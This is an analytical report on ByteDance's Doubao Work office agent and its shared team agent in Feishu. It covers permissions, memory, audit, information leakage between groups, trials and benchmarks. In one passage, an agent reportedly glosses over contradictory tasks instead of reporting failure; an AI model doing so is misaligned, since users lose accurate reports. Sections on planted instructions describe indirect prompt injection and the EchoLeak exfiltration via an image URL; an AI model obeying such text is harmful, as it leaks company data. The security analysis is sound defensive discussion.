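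The agent's memory could also keep data from a file after the user loses access to it. According to Zhidx, Doubao Work remembers how a user changed a slide deck and what the final version looked like, and applies this the next time. Remembering that the manager likes short titles is harmless, but the agent might also remember figures from the slides. If the manager then moves to another department, Feishu can stop the agent from opening the budget, but that does not remove anything already in memory. ByteDance has not explained how it handles this.

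It is also unclear who receives a company's data when users choose outside models. ifeng Tech reports that business customers don't need to buy these models separately, because ByteDance deducts the usage from their AI credits, but the article doesn't cover where the models run. If ByteDance runs copies on its own servers, the text of a company's documents doesn't have to leave ByteDance. If it forwards requests to the developers, another company receives that text, and the promise about training would have to bind that company too. This concern is stronger for outside agents that customers connect to Feishu themselves, because Feishu can restrict what such an agent reads but can't control what the agent's maker does with the text afterwards.

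### What administrators control

Long lists five areas of protection against different risks: device access, permissions, usage allowances, encryption and audit. Device controls can keep an unknown computer from connecting to the company's account. Encryption protects data from outsiders who intercept it or steal a disk, but it does little about mistakes by the agent, because the text must be readable for the model to process it.

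Allowances mainly control costs. Administrators can cap usage by department or person, see how many tokens people have used, and set tighter limits on expensive kinds of task. ifeng Tech reports that administrators can also decide which members, departments or groups may use which models. This setting can also protect data. For example, a company that trusts ByteDance's own models but not outside ones can switch off the outside models for its finance department and leave them on for marketing.

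Audit is the most important of the five for the budget example. According to Jiemian, managers can see how people use agents, what permissions the agents have, what they cost and a record of what they did. If the Chengdu plan leaks, such a record could show that the manager's agent opened the budget at 10:02 and saved a page in the project folder at 10:04. The company could then work out what happened and correct the sharing settings, but only if the record lists each document the agent read. A log that contains only "created a document, 3,000 tokens" would be of little help. ByteDance doesn't specify in its announcements whether the record has this detail, or whether administrators can read what employees type to the agent.

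### Instructions planted in messages and files

All these controls assume that the agent is trying to do what its user wants. Someone else can interfere with that by writing instructions into material the agent will read, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

It works because a language model receives everything as text. The user's request, the group chat messages and a document's contents arrive together, and the model has to infer from wording and context which parts are commands and which are only information. Developers mark the parts and train models to ignore commands in documents. This helps, but the boundary is less firm than the one between a program and the data it processes.

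A supplier could send a company a quotation as a document, with a request in small white letters at the end to look up the other suppliers' bids and include their prices in the reply. A buyer then asks the agent to summarise the quotation and draft an answer. If the model follows the planted text, it searches for the other bids. Inherited permissions don't prevent this, since the buyer is allowed to read all the bids. They do limit the damage, because an agent working for a trainee would find much less. The buyer may notice the prices when checking the draft, but can't check it first if the agent is allowed to send the reply by itself.

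In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security published an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a user's emails, files and chats much as Doubao Work draws on Feishu. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's filter. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The instructions led Copilot to put confidential information into the web address of an image, and the employee's software sent that information out when it automatically loaded the image. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw before publication and said no customers had been affected.

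EchoLeak doesn't show whether the same trick would work on Doubao Work, which is different software with different filters. But Doubao Work has the three abilities that make such attacks possible: it reads private company material, reads text by outsiders (on websites, for instance), and can send information out by filling in forms or publishing pages. Removing any one of these would block this kind of theft, but would also make the agent much less useful. Practical defences restrict these abilities instead, for example by filtering incoming text, limiting the addresses to which the agent can send data, and asking the user before anything leaves the company. ByteDance describes permissions, audit and usage limits in its launch and September texts, but no defence aimed at planted instructions.

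### Whether companies will hand over their core data

Houxue Business doubts that every company will entrust its core business data to an agent. It singles out manufacturing, finance, healthcare and retail, where internal systems are complicated, permissions are strict and an interruption is expensive. For Zhang too, a key question is whether companies will give agents enough information and authority to be useful. These are reasonable predictions about customers, but neither writer cites a company that refused for this reason.

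ByteDance advertises Doubao Work as having three qualities, one of which is that it "keeps to the rules" (守规矩). By this it means that the agent uses a company's existing permissions, keeps company data separate and leaves a record that administrators can check. Another argument in ByteDance's favour is that companies already on Feishu decided years ago to trust it with their chats and documents. However, they now also have to decide whether to let software read that material in bulk and act on it.

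This argument is weaker outside Feishu. A factory that connects its production system to the agent gives ByteDance's software access to data the factory had kept elsewhere, which may be more sensitive than anything in its chats. The decision may also be hard to reverse. Zhang notes that a company can replace a model fairly easily, but identities, permission settings and years of work records are difficult to move to another platform.

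A cautious company could start with meeting notes and leave its production system unconnected. It has less control over what the agent can read inside Feishu, because the agent inherits its user's permission to read files. ByteDance's launch and September announcements mention no setting that would let the twelve readers of a budget open it but block their agents from doing so.

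## The AI coworker: one agent shared by a team

The AI coworker, the team agent that ByteDance added in September 2026, has its own account in Feishu. Colleagues can add it to group chats, invite it to meetings and give it work there.

At first, only companies in an early trial could use the AI coworker, which was then called Doubao Work Partner. GeekPark (极客公园, 2026) reports in *豆包工作 AI 同事发布* that more than a thousand companies had done so by the general release on 3 December. That release mainly widened access. Houxue Business argues that it brought more than a change of name, because the product had moved from helping individuals towards working in teams. But ifanr's *豆包工作和飞书，把中国第一个团队 Agent 拉进了工作群*, published on the day of the September launch, already describes an agent that several departments could share and that attended meetings for absent colleagues.

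The case for a shared agent is that personal agents speed up only part of the work. GeekPark writes that employees with their own AI tools produce code and plans much faster, but their teams speed up far less because people still wait for replies and pass information between groups by hand. It gives no measurements to support this.

| | Personal agent | AI coworker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Acts under the user's Feishu account | Has its own name and entry in the staff directory |
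| Access in Feishu | Whatever the user may see and do | The groups it has joined, and the documents and applications that people authorise for it |
| Memory | One user's work and preferences | Working rules and project history for the whole team |
| Who assigns work | The user | Any permitted colleague, in a chat, document or meeting |
| Who receives the result | The user, who usually passes it on | The group or meeting that asked, or whoever has to act next |

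The agent sometimes starts work without being assigned a task. In September, ifanr's staff told it to help whenever a certain kind of request came up, and it stored this as a standing instruction.

### How the agent joins a company

An employee can create an ordinary Feishu bot by sending one message. Creating an AI coworker takes longer because an administrator first has to give the employee permission. According to ifanr, the employee then chooses the agent's name, picture, department and reporting manager, and specifies which colleagues it may work with. Once an administrator approves the application, the agent appears in the directory.

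According to the Feishu help-centre text that Houxue Business relays, administrators can control who may create agents and require approval for each agent that joins the organisation. A company with 2,000 employees could let only ten of them create agents and still review each agent before it joins.

An agent's department can affect what it can read. GeekPark had arranged access by department, so its agent could immediately open the department's shared documents. In a company with similar settings, an agent put in the finance department only to make it easy to find might see more than its creator intended.

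The reporting manager's role is less clear. 上观新闻's *豆包工作向企业开放 “AI同事”，支持团队共用AI、协同开展工作* (2026), which follows ByteDance's announcement, says that companies can require the person responsible to confirm important operations. That person could be the reporting manager, but the article doesn't say so. If the agent sends a customer the wrong price, the company can look up which manager to call in the directory, but that manager may never have seen the message.

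An administrator also approves the agent only once, but its access can keep growing. GeekPark's staff started adding their agent to project groups within days. An agent approved for the events team in December may by March also be in groups that discuss salaries and a lawsuit.

### From a message to a reminder

Suppose a company is preparing a stand at a trade fair and keeps its list of jobs in Feishu Base. Zhou, in marketing, hears from the printer that the poster has to be ready by the 12th, not the 16th. Zhou mentions the AI coworker in the trade fair group and asks whether the designers can manage this. The example is hypothetical, but ifanr's two articles describe all the necessary functions. The agent could proceed like this:

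1. It reads the recent messages to find out which poster Zhou means.
2. It looks up the poster in Feishu Base and finds that Sun, a designer, is responsible for it.
3. It asks Sun in the designers' group, which Zhou has never joined.
4. When Sun agrees, it changes the deadline in the Base record to the 12th.
5. It tells the trade fair group that the deadline has moved.
6. It creates a to-do item for Sun, sends a reminder shortly before the 12th and asks again if Sun doesn't respond.

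Zhou's personal agent could have found and changed the record. But it couldn't have followed the discussion in the designers' group, and Sun couldn't have used it to continue the task.

The task could also start in a meeting, if the meeting's owner has turned on AI summaries and allowed agents to join. Someone calls the agent by name and asks about the poster. While the participants move on to the next item, the agent checks Feishu Base and the group chats and contacts Sun if information is missing. It reports back before the meeting ends, and can then update the record and set the reminder as before.

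If the company has ordered two posters, the agent may choose the wrong one in the first step. The remaining steps would still run normally, and the reminder would go to the wrong designer. Step 5 is the best chance to catch the mistake, provided the message names the poster and gives both dates. Everyone in the group can see the change, which is an advantage over a personal agent, but each person may assume that someone else has checked it.

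A reader can also check which sources the agent consulted. When GeekPark asked for an overview of an event, the agent's task record showed that it had read several group chats and the related documents and Base tables.

### Shared memory

What one colleague teaches the AI coworker also applies when it works with the others. For example, ifanr's editors could correct how it handled model names and prices, and it would use the corrections in later tasks. People with access to the management pages can read and edit what the agent has remembered. They can also turn a proven method into a Skill, so colleagues don't have to copy instructions and upload the same material again.

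Besides working methods, DoNews' *豆包工作打出“团队Agent”牌，Workbuddy、千问会跟吗？* lists group conversations, documents, meeting decisions and project progress among the contents of the memory, and says the agent can use these across groups and projects. The knowledge also stays when employees leave. A rule such as "include tax in all prices" is seldom secret and can be shared freely, but people who discuss a customer's threat to cancel may not want other groups to know about it.

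Even harmless rules can conflict. If the marketing team tells the agent to round figures to the nearest thousand, the finance team may get rounded figures in its next report without knowing why. ByteDance has not explained whose correction takes priority, or whether a rule can apply to only one department. DoNews says companies can create several AI coworkers for different departments, which can prevent some of these conflicts. A Skill is also easier to control than a general memory, since the agent loads it for one kind of task and colleagues can read it.

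The sources differ slightly on who decides that a method is good enough to share. ifanr describes staff turning methods into Skills, while 上观新闻 writes that the AI coworker turns verified methods into shared memory and Skills. If the agent does this on its own, much depends on what counts as verified, because a lack of complaints about a report may only mean that nobody read it closely.

Shared memory also makes planted instructions more dangerous. If the agent stored a command hidden in a supplier's document, the command could affect tasks for colleagues who had never opened it. An administrator could delete the stored command, but would have to find it first.

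### Working in other business systems

Many companies keep orders, stock and production records outside Feishu. Like the personal agent, the AI coworker can reach these through connectors or by operating the software on screen. A connector needs a programming interface that accepts requests from other software, which some older systems lack. According to ifanr, a company can also write its own plug-ins and set up a network channel to systems that run only on its internal network.

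A connector can limit the agent to particular operations. If the connector to a stock system offers "look up an item" and "change a quantity" but not "delete an item", the agent can't delete anything through it, whoever asks. With computer use, the agent can try any button visible to the account it's using, so that account's permissions matter much more.

The company can have the agent act with the permissions of the employee handling the task or use a shared service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Suppose a warehouse supervisor is allowed to change stock quantities, but a trainee is only allowed to view them. The trainee asks the agent to change the number of kettles from 30 to 50.

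If the agent acts with employees' permissions, the stock system should refuse the request. When He makes the same request, the system accepts it and probably records the change under He's name. This makes it easy to see who requested the change, but it could also make He look responsible for the agent's typing error, unless the record shows that software made the entry.

This arrangement is awkward for work that has no single requester, such as checking stock every night or carrying out a decision that five people made in a meeting. ByteDance has not explained whose permissions apply in such cases. If the company picks He's permissions, the nightly check may stop when He changes jobs.

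A service account avoids that problem, but it would need permission to change quantities if He is to change them through the agent. The stock system would then accept Lin's request too, because both requests come from the same account. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with more rights to act for them. To prevent it, the agent or the connector has to check who is asking before it sends the request. The stock system's log shows only the service account, so the company has to match the time of the change with the conversation in Feishu to find Lin.

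A sensible compromise would be to use a service account to read information that the whole group is allowed to see, and employees' permissions to make changes. A service account can also have fewer rights than any employee. Hua Xin and ifanr disagree about whether the shared agent has the user's permissions or its own, which may be because companies can choose either arrangement. Hua's description fits a company that has chosen employees' permissions for its business systems, and ifanr's fits the agent's account in Feishu.

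As another safeguard, a person must confirm key operations such as changing a system or joining a group outside the company, according to GeekPark. 上观新闻 reports that companies can set up this confirmation, which suggests that they might have to turn it on. It also matters who confirms. If Lin can approve Lin's own request, confirmation may catch a typing error but won't stop Lin from exceeding the trainee's rights.

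TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026) lists handling approvals and sending company emails among the agent's tasks. "Handling" could mean filling in a request and forwarding it, or deciding whether to grant it. A company should find out which it means before giving a shared agent an account that can approve purchases.

### What the agent may carry from one group to another

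Employees also belong to groups with different members, and companies rely on them to judge what to repeat in each. A finance director who learns in the management group that the company may drop a supplier will normally not mention it in the purchasing group, although no setting in Feishu enforces this. DoNews writes that the AI coworker works within the same security boundary as a human employee, but that boundary was never meant to replace an employee's discretion.

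GeekPark presents it as a benefit that employees can get news from groups they don't belong to, as long as the agent is a member. A personal agent that inherits its user's permissions could not do this. In group chats, the shared agent's access therefore seems to determine what it can pass on, even when the person asking has less access. In September, the agent generated a similar description for ifanr, in which its permissions depended on the groups, resources and applications that people had authorised. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but ifanr also had the agent look up a discussion in one group and report the conclusions in another.

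Suppose the agent belongs to both the management group and the purchasing group. Tang, a buyer who is not in the management group, asks in the purchasing group whether there is any reason not to sign a two-year contract with the packaging supplier. The most helpful answer is that management may drop that supplier next month, but it would leak information from the management group to everyone in the purchasing group.

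A strict rule would prevent this by letting the agent use a message in its answer only if everyone in the receiving group could already read it. But the rule would also remove much of the product's value. If all the buyers were already in the management group, the agent could save them a search, but it couldn't tell them anything they couldn't already read. Passing on useful news and leaking a secret are technically the same operation, so the agent needs to know what the people in the original group would want shared.

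Feishu gives companies a fairly crude way to express this. Administrators can restrict an agent to certain people and departments. Anyone else can't find it in search, chat with it privately or invite it to a meeting. This limits who can question the agent, but people without access can presumably still read its messages in a group they share with it.

Companies can also mark a sensitive group as private, and the agent then doesn't share messages from it with other groups. In the example, this should stop the agent from telling Tang about the supplier. Since someone has to mark the group, groups are probably not private by default, and a manager who creates one to discuss redundancies would have to remember to change the setting.

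The private setting also doesn't distinguish between recipients. An agent in ten groups could carry information along 90 routes, from each group to the nine others. Each group has one switch, which closes all nine of its outgoing routes at once. Management therefore can't use this switch alone to let the agent inform the legal team but not the buyers.

GeekPark and ifanr both describe the private setting as a barrier between groups, which leaves several cases open:

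- Tang might ask the same question in a private chat with the agent, which is not a group.
- The agent might record the decision about the supplier in a document or a Base table that the buyers can open.
- It might have remembered the discussion before anyone made the group private.
- It might advise Tang to wait a month before signing, which repeats no message but gives Tang a strong hint.

According to 上观新闻's report of ByteDance's announcement, companies can isolate sensitive information, but this is too general to settle any of these cases. The help-centre text that Houxue Business relays covers creating, approving and paying for agents. A company could test the four cases itself with an invented secret before adding the agent to an important group.

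Separate agents offer stronger protection. GeekPark describes a clothing company where one agent analyses the central database and another, which can't open the database, passes the resulting advice to shops. The second agent can't reveal figures it never received, however a shop manager words a question. The company still has to control what the first agent passes to the second. In the supplier example, the simplest solution is to keep the purchasing team's agent out of the management group.

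Groups with members from other companies need more care. GeekPark reports that a carmaker has added an AI coworker to project groups with its driving-technology partner, where the agent shares only the progress of their joint project. A person has to approve an agent before it joins an outside group, but may not check each message it later sends there. Outsiders in the group can also write to the agent, so they can easily give it misleading instructions.

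### Comparison with Claude Tag

Reviewers compared the AI coworker with Claude Tag, a shared agent from the American AI company Anthropic. Claude Tag joins conversations in Slack, a workplace chat platform, where it can also write code and analyse data. ifanr called ByteDance's version the first product of this type in China. ByteDance claims only that it was the first Chinese team agent with its own employee identity.

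ifanr cites a podcast in which engineers working on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, estimated that 70% to 80% of their work went through Claude Tag. This suggests that a shared agent can become part of a team's routine. But these engineers work for the company that makes it, and they write software for a living, so the figure says little about how much a purchasing department would use one.

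In ifanr's view, Feishu has an advantage over Slack because its chats, documents, tables and approvals are all in one system with one set of permissions, while Slack relies more on other companies' applications. Slack also has its own documents and lists, so this is a difference of degree. Feishu's advantage helps with the trade fair poster because the agent finds the discussion, the record and the to-do list in the same place. A company that keeps its project records in other software would lose most of this advantage, because the AI coworker would need connectors, as an agent in Slack would.

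## What reporters' trials and formal certification found

Much of the published evidence on how well Doubao Work performs comes from Chinese technology reporters who tried it on their own work. ByteDance gave the outlet ifanr access before the release, so ifanr's *实测豆包工作* (2026) appeared on the morning of the launch. Other reporters downloaded the finished product that day. It is unclear whether any of these outlets has a commercial relationship with ByteDance.

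### Trials in the first week

ifanr gave the agent a brief for an event, a list of registrations and several suppliers' quotations. It asked for a plan in Word, a budget analysis in Excel and slides for an internal proposal. The agent produced all three as ordinary editable files and added speaker's notes to the slides. It also turned a table of work orders into a web page and made posters and a video from a brand guide. ifanr considered the results good enough to use as they were. It doesn't mention adding up the quotations to see whether the budget was right, and a wrong total would have looked just as finished.

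In ifanr's more unusual tasks, which used Feishu, the agent picked out a reporter's best articles and presented them on a web page without changing the originals' access settings. When asked to have the reporter's boss check the page, it identified the boss from Feishu's staff records and sent a message marked as coming from Doubao. It also built a page of AI news that updated itself from a table in Feishu Base. These tasks show that the connection to Feishu works. The choice of articles is a matter of taste, and ifanr did not give any of the tasks to a rival agent or a colleague for comparison.

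Zhidx's *深度体验豆包工作48小时* (2026) came out two days after the launch. Its reporter first asked the agent for a study of the AI office industry. The agent loaded a Skill for industry research, outlined topics from market size to government policy, and wrote a report of about 25,000 Chinese characters citing 47 sources. It then condensed the report into 14 slides with tables and source notes.

Zhidx describes the report as clearly structured and of some reference value. According to the article, the agent checked its own work for layout problems, such as text running off the slide and garbled characters, and the slides needed only small changes afterwards. The article doesn't mention anyone opening the 47 sources, and a cited page could still give a different figure from the report. Checking one claim per source, at three minutes each, would have taken less than two and a half of the 48 hours.

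Zhidx's test in Feishu is more informative because the agent's first attempt failed. The reporter asked how the newsroom's coverage of IFA, the electronics fair in Berlin, was progressing. A search of the company's knowledge found no direct match, so the agent, without help, looked for the group chat by its approximate name, read the messages and followed links to the project plan and a schedule in Feishu Base. It wrote a weekly report from these. When the report showed one story at zero progress, the reporter had the agent remind the colleague responsible, and the reminder included the topic and deadline. The agent took the zero-progress figure from the schedule, and Zhidx doesn't say whether the schedule was up to date.

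The agent also cropped dozens of conference photos to show only the projected slides. It examined each photo separately, so it could handle those taken at an angle, but it was slow. The reporter checked some of the results, and all the slides in those were complete. The article describes no other human check. Zhidx also did not test any rival product on the same tasks.

Zhidx concludes that Doubao Work is a digital employee that can handle a job from beginning to end, but adds that its stability on complex tasks and its suitability for large companies have yet to be proven over time. This caveat considerably weakens the conclusion, since an employee who can handle a whole job is normally expected to do it reliably.

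The most careful checks are in *实测“豆包工作”：68块雇了个不摸鱼的AI长工* (2026), by Hao Xin (郝鑫) and Gao Xiaoyang (高晓阳) of the outlet Guangzi Xingqiu (光子星球). They ran five tests on launch day and state what they compared in each.

| Task | What the reporters checked | Errors they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read 116 articles in a cloud drive and build a web page with a summary and tags for each | A sample of the summaries and tags, against the articles | None |
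| Change the author's introduction and one tag on that page | The rest of the page, screen by screen | None |
| List the morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai on 5 September, with journey times and fares, in a spreadsheet | The figures, against the booking site Ctrip | None |
| Sort a downloads folder on a locked computer, on instructions from a phone | The sorted files | None |
| Have a squad of three agents research a month of news about office AI and outline an article | The news items and links, for inventions | None |

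Hao and Gao rated the second test, the edit to part of a page, highest. The train search ran in a separate browser inside Doubao Work while the reporters kept using their own browser.

Four of these tasks have a definite right answer that a person can check in minutes. The outline is harder to check. Hao and Gao established that the squad hadn't made anything up, but it could still have left out the month's most important news. The reporters chose the tests to show how Doubao Work differs from WorkBuddy and Alibaba's office agent, but they describe results only for Doubao Work. The other two might have done just as well, for example at finding the trains.

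### The team agent in ifanr's newsroom

ifanr again had early access when it tried the shared agent in September, a few months before the general release. ifanr asked it to suggest AI news every morning, judge whether each item was worth covering, and learn from the editors' reactions. The article doesn't give the number of suggestions the editors took up, which would have been a simple measure of the agent's news judgement.

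The editors also gave the agent a plug-in they had built for formatting WeChat articles. Colleagues suggested improvements in the group chat. When one asked for a way to download an article in Markdown, a simple text format, the agent recorded the request, changed the code and posted a new version in less than ten minutes. Other colleagues then found bugs, and the agent asked them for screenshots and screen recordings. ifanr reports that the agent could find and fix the faults itself.

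The clearest failure in ifanr's and Zhidx's trials was that the plug-in's faults came to light only after several people had used it. ifanr doesn't say how many bugs there were, whether the agent had introduced them or how long the repairs took. The ten minutes therefore cover only a first version, which colleagues then tested. If five colleagues spent 15 minutes each, the ten-minute figure leaves out 75 minutes of their work.

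By December ifanr had used the agent for about three months and had given it the ongoing job of project coordinator. It entered story ideas in Feishu Base, checked when the video team was free and answered questions about unfinished articles during meetings. It also built a dashboard that showed, among other things, the state of the evidence for each story. Staff used a connector to have it turn data into web pages and publish them on the company's internal network.

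Three months of continued use is better evidence than a weekend's trial, because newsrooms soon drop a tool that makes more work than it saves. According to the headline, the staff can no longer do without the agent. But the article came out on the day ByteDance opened the product to all enterprise customers, and it doesn't count wrong deadlines, misdirected reminders or corrections by editors. ifanr could have made such a count by having an editor compare a hundred changes in the Base table with the messages that prompted them, since three months of coordination should have left plenty of changes to check.

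All these trials took place at media companies, and none used tasks set by accountants or warehouse planners, so the work was mostly finding, summarising and presenting text.

### Criticism and complaints

A June comparison by Qi Yue (七月), *给五款国产Agent上了压力测试* (2026), is less flattering. Qi gave the same tasks to five Chinese agents, including WorkBuddy and Doubao's office task mode, the forerunner of Doubao Work. One task was to build a checklist for new employees with progress tracking and reminders. Doubao's version had the most functions of the five, but while building it, Doubao showed the user the names of its internal tools and raw program data, which Qi likens to reading a programmer's log. Wukong, an agent that works with the office platform DingTalk, created a real DingTalk document with real reminders. WorkBuddy, in its planning mode, asked two rounds of questions and estimated the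 cost before it started.

Qi then gave the agents deliberately contradictory tasks to see what they would do when they couldn't succeed. According to the headline, WorkBuddy plainly reported that it couldn't do the work, while Doubao glossed over the problem.

For office work this is a more serious fault than an ugly log. Suppose a manager asks for a one-page summary of an event, and the registration list has 52 names while the organiser's notes mention 40 guests. If the agent reports the conflict, the manager can resolve it with one message. If it picks a number and writes a fluent page around it, the manager may not learn of the problem until the caterer points it out. Doubao Work launched with Doubao 2.1 Pro, the same model that paying users of the June mode had, so it may have the same tendency, though ByteDance may have corrected it with better instructions. ifanr, Zhidx and Guangzi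 Xingqiu describe no task that the agent should have refused or questioned.

Qi also cites a survey by the research firm Analysys on what bothers users of agents in general. Misunderstood requests came first, at 46%, followed by output that fell short of expectations, at 42%. Slow responses, trouble with large files and interrupted tasks ranked lower. The launch-week trials may understate the top two problems, because technology reporters know how to word a request for an agent and often pick tasks that suit it, while an office worker might just type "sort out the figures for Thursday".

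Zheng Shijing argues that Doubao Work depends too heavily on Feishu. In Zheng's view, a new team has few documents and meeting notes for the agent to draw on, and the agent may do little better than others on outside material, such as competitors' websites or industry reports. Zheng infers this from the product's design and reports no test of it. The reporters' trials don't settle the question. ifanr and Zhidx already kept their articles and schedules in Feishu, so the conditions favoured the agent. It did work with outside material in the train search and Zhidx's industry report, but no rival agent was given the same tasks for comparison.

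### SuperCLUE's comparison of eight office agents

Doubao Work came first among eight office agents that the Chinese testing organisation SuperCLUE compared in October 2026. 中金在线's *SuperCLUE办公AI测评* (2026) reports that SuperCLUE gave the agents 13 kinds of task in document processing, data analysis and writing, and graded the finished Word files, slides, spreadsheets and charts.

| Product | Total | Document processing | Data analysis |
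| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao Work | 85.33 | 87.12 | 81.50 |
| Kimi Work | 84.57 | not given | 88.00 |
| WorkBuddy (Tencent) | 83.99 | 82.45 | 86.13 |
| Baidu Dazi (百度搭子) | 82.68 | 82.93 | not given |
| Qwen's office agent (千问办公) | 78.38 | not given | not given |
| SenseTime Raccoon (商汤小浣熊) | 69.20 | not given | not given |
| iFlytek Spark Work (讯飞星火工作) | 69.12 | not given | not given |
| Nano Work (纳米Work) | 53.13 | not given | not given |

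Doubao Work leads Kimi Work by only 0.76 points overall. If the 13 kinds of task count equally, ten more points on one of them would have put Kimi Work ahead. The article doesn't say how many times SuperCLUE ran each task, so outsiders can't tell whether a second round would have produced the same winner.

The order also depends on how SuperCLUE weights the three areas. The eight products averaged 78.93 in document processing, 71.72 in data analysis and 73.62 in writing. With equal weights, the average total would be 74.76, but the totals in the table average 75.80. If the total is a weighted average of the three areas, document processing must make up at least 41% of it. Document processing is Doubao Work's best area, while Kimi Work leads in the other two, so a different weighting could put Kimi Work first.

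The results for each area are more useful to a buyer. Doubao Work scored 4.19 points higher than the next-best product in document processing, but 6.5 points lower than Kimi Work in data analysis. This is somewhat encouraging for a company that wants contracts reformatted, but a sales manager combining three regional spreadsheets should probably also try Kimi Work and WorkBuddy.

A score of 85 doesn't mean that the agent completed 85% of its tasks correctly, because a report with one wrong total might lose only a few points even though the user can't send it out. On *SaaS-Bench*, Doubao 2.1 Pro fully resolved 1.9% of tasks, the same share as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 High, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved none, according to Zheng. SuperCLUE's tasks may be easier, but the way of scoring probably explains part of the gap between the SuperCLUE and *SaaS-Bench* results.

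SuperCLUE also assessed whether the agents respected security and permission limits, but the article gives no separate score for this.

The result may also be out of date already. In September, according to Guangzi Xingqiu's *办公Agent之战，才刚刚找到战场* (2026), Doubao Work by default chose between its two Doubao models based on the task's difficulty. Most users couldn't add outside models until 12 November, after SuperCLUE had published, so the October test probably didn't cover Doubao Work running on DeepSeek, which users can now select.

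### The two certifications

In its launch text, ByteDance says that Doubao Work is among the first office agents in China to have passed two certifications, one for office-agent capability and one for a cloud benchmark. Yang Liang's version of the text gives no issuing body, test items, pass mark or score. TMTPost's launch-day brief and Zhidx repeat the claim without adding these details. Both place it in their passages on security, and Zhidx links it to the product's compliance with companies' requirements. Going by their names, though, the certifications cover the agent's capability and its cloud performance, and neither name mentions data protection.

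A likely candidate for the issuer is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信通院), a government research institute that assesses many Chinese AI products. This is a guess from how similar products advertise themselves. Three examples from the same summer give an idea of what such an assessment involves:

- WPS Comate, a programming assistant from the software company Kingsoft Office, passed a CAICT assessment with 100 compulsory tests. 中金在线's *中国信通院评估结果出炉* (2026) gives the overall result as "pass".
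- WorkBuddy passed a CAICT assessment of agents with 57 items in five areas, according to 市象's *头部企业的AI底座，为何选择WorkBuddy？* (2026), a promotional article.
- On 28 July, CAICT and the security company 360 began drafting a standard for the capabilities of office agents in companies, as ITBear's *360联合中国信通院共建企业办公智能体“标尺”* (2026) reports. 360's own Nano Work serves as the product for trying out the requirements.

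The WPS and WorkBuddy articles also place their products in the "first batch" (首批) to pass, as ByteDance does. Buyers can infer from this roughly when a product passed, but a batch can be any size and isn't ranked. The third example shows how close standards bodies and vendors can be. A company that helps write the requirements knows them well, but this evidently doesn't guarantee good work, since Nano Work came last in SuperCLUE's comparison three months later.

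Passing certification would at least show that someone outside ByteDance had checked a fixed list of functions and found them acceptable. A buyer may then not need to test whether the agent can open a spreadsheet or export slides, but still wouldn't know how often the exported slides are correct.

How strict the test is depends partly on how many attempts are allowed. If an agent succeeds at each item 95% of the time and must pass all 57 items of an assessment like WorkBuddy's at the first attempt, its chance of being certified is about 5% (0.95^57). If the assessors allow three attempts per item and the attempts are independent, the same agent's chance rises to more than 99%. A reader who doesn't know the rules therefore can't tell how hard the test was to pass.

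"Cloud benchmark" is even vaguer, since it could refer to the cloud computer on which Doubao Work runs long tasks, the speed of the service or the quality of the model's answers. ByteDance announced the result at the launch, so the certified version must date from August or earlier and predates the shared agent, the workbenches and the outside models. ByteDance could clear up most of this by publishing the two test reports.

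### From capability to reliability

Hao and Gao's spreadsheet shows that Doubao Work can collect train times from a website without mistakes, but five tasks give little evidence of how often the agent succeeds. An agent that fails 20% of tasks would still pass all five about a third of the time (0.8^5). Even if the tasks were a fair sample of office work, five successes would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 45%. Showing with the same confidence that the agent fails less than 5% of the time would take 59 tasks in a row without a failure.

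The 116 article summaries come closer to such a number. If Hao and Gao had checked all of them and found no errors, the error rate for summaries of this kind would very probably be below 2.6%. However, they checked only a sample and didn't give its size. If they checked 20 and found no errors, the limit would be about 14%. Either limit would apply only to summaries, because an agent that summarizes an article correctly can still add up a budget wrongly.

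A company could get a better estimate by testing the agent on its own work. It could give Doubao Work and a rival 60 jobs that its staff have already finished, then have a manager grade the agents' results and the staff's originals by the standard expected of staff, without knowing who or what produced each one. It should also record how many minutes each result takes to check and correct, since an agent that saves an hour of writing but adds 50 minutes of checking saves only ten minutes.

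The trials so far support using Doubao Work for jobs that the user can check at a glance, such as sorting a folder or listing trains. They provide no basis for estimating how often it will get a budget wrong when nobody checks its work.

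## What customers report from their own work

Companies that use Doubao Work every day can describe how it works on farms, in factories and in engineering departments, which the reporters' trials didn't cover. The four most notable cases are the dairy company Adopt A Cow (认养一头牛), the skin-care and ingredients maker Bloomage Biotech, the carmaker IM Motors and the car-parts supplier Bosch. Nearly all the figures come from the customers, through articles that often read like advertising.

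### Milk and cows at Adopt A Cow

Adopt A Cow has to estimate every day whether it will have too much or too little raw milk. When a production line broke down, staff used to pass the news from one department to the next and recalculate supply and demand at each stage. The company now has four AI coworkers for this work. According to ifanr, they handle milk supply, production progress, shipments between warehouses, and customers' orders.

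When someone reports a breakdown in a group chat, an agent picks out the details and updates the company's records. It then applies fixed rules to work out the shortage and the regions affected, and sends a plan to the person responsible. That person has to confirm the plan before the agents carry it out and enter the result in the business system.

According to case data the company supplied, the daily milk estimate now takes 30 minutes instead of four hours, and warnings of an imbalance can go out 48 hours ahead. This could mean 48 hours before the imbalance or 48 hours earlier than the old warnings. The company gives no figure for accuracy, although a dairy weighs the milk it receives and could easily compare each estimate with the actual amount.

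ifanr wrote on 3 December that the arrangement had run for four months, so it began in early August, before ByteDance released either Doubao Work or the shared agent. The customer may have started with an earlier ByteDance product, or it may be counting the time it spent preparing its data and rules.

Adopt A Cow also reportedly uses the agent for health alerts on about 7,000 milking cows, replacing a daily screening that took two people an hour. ifanr's account of the four agents doesn't include this case, so these figures are harder to trace to the company.

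Two people working for an hour have 7,200 seconds, or about one second per cow, which is too little time to examine the animals. They were probably looking through data for unusual values. A promotional article on China.com (中华网), *认养一头牛这个牌子怎么样？* (2026), describes the company's existing platform, which combines milking, feeding and environmental records for more than 110,000 cows. The agent seems to have taken over the last step of an already digital system, for only about 6% of the herd.

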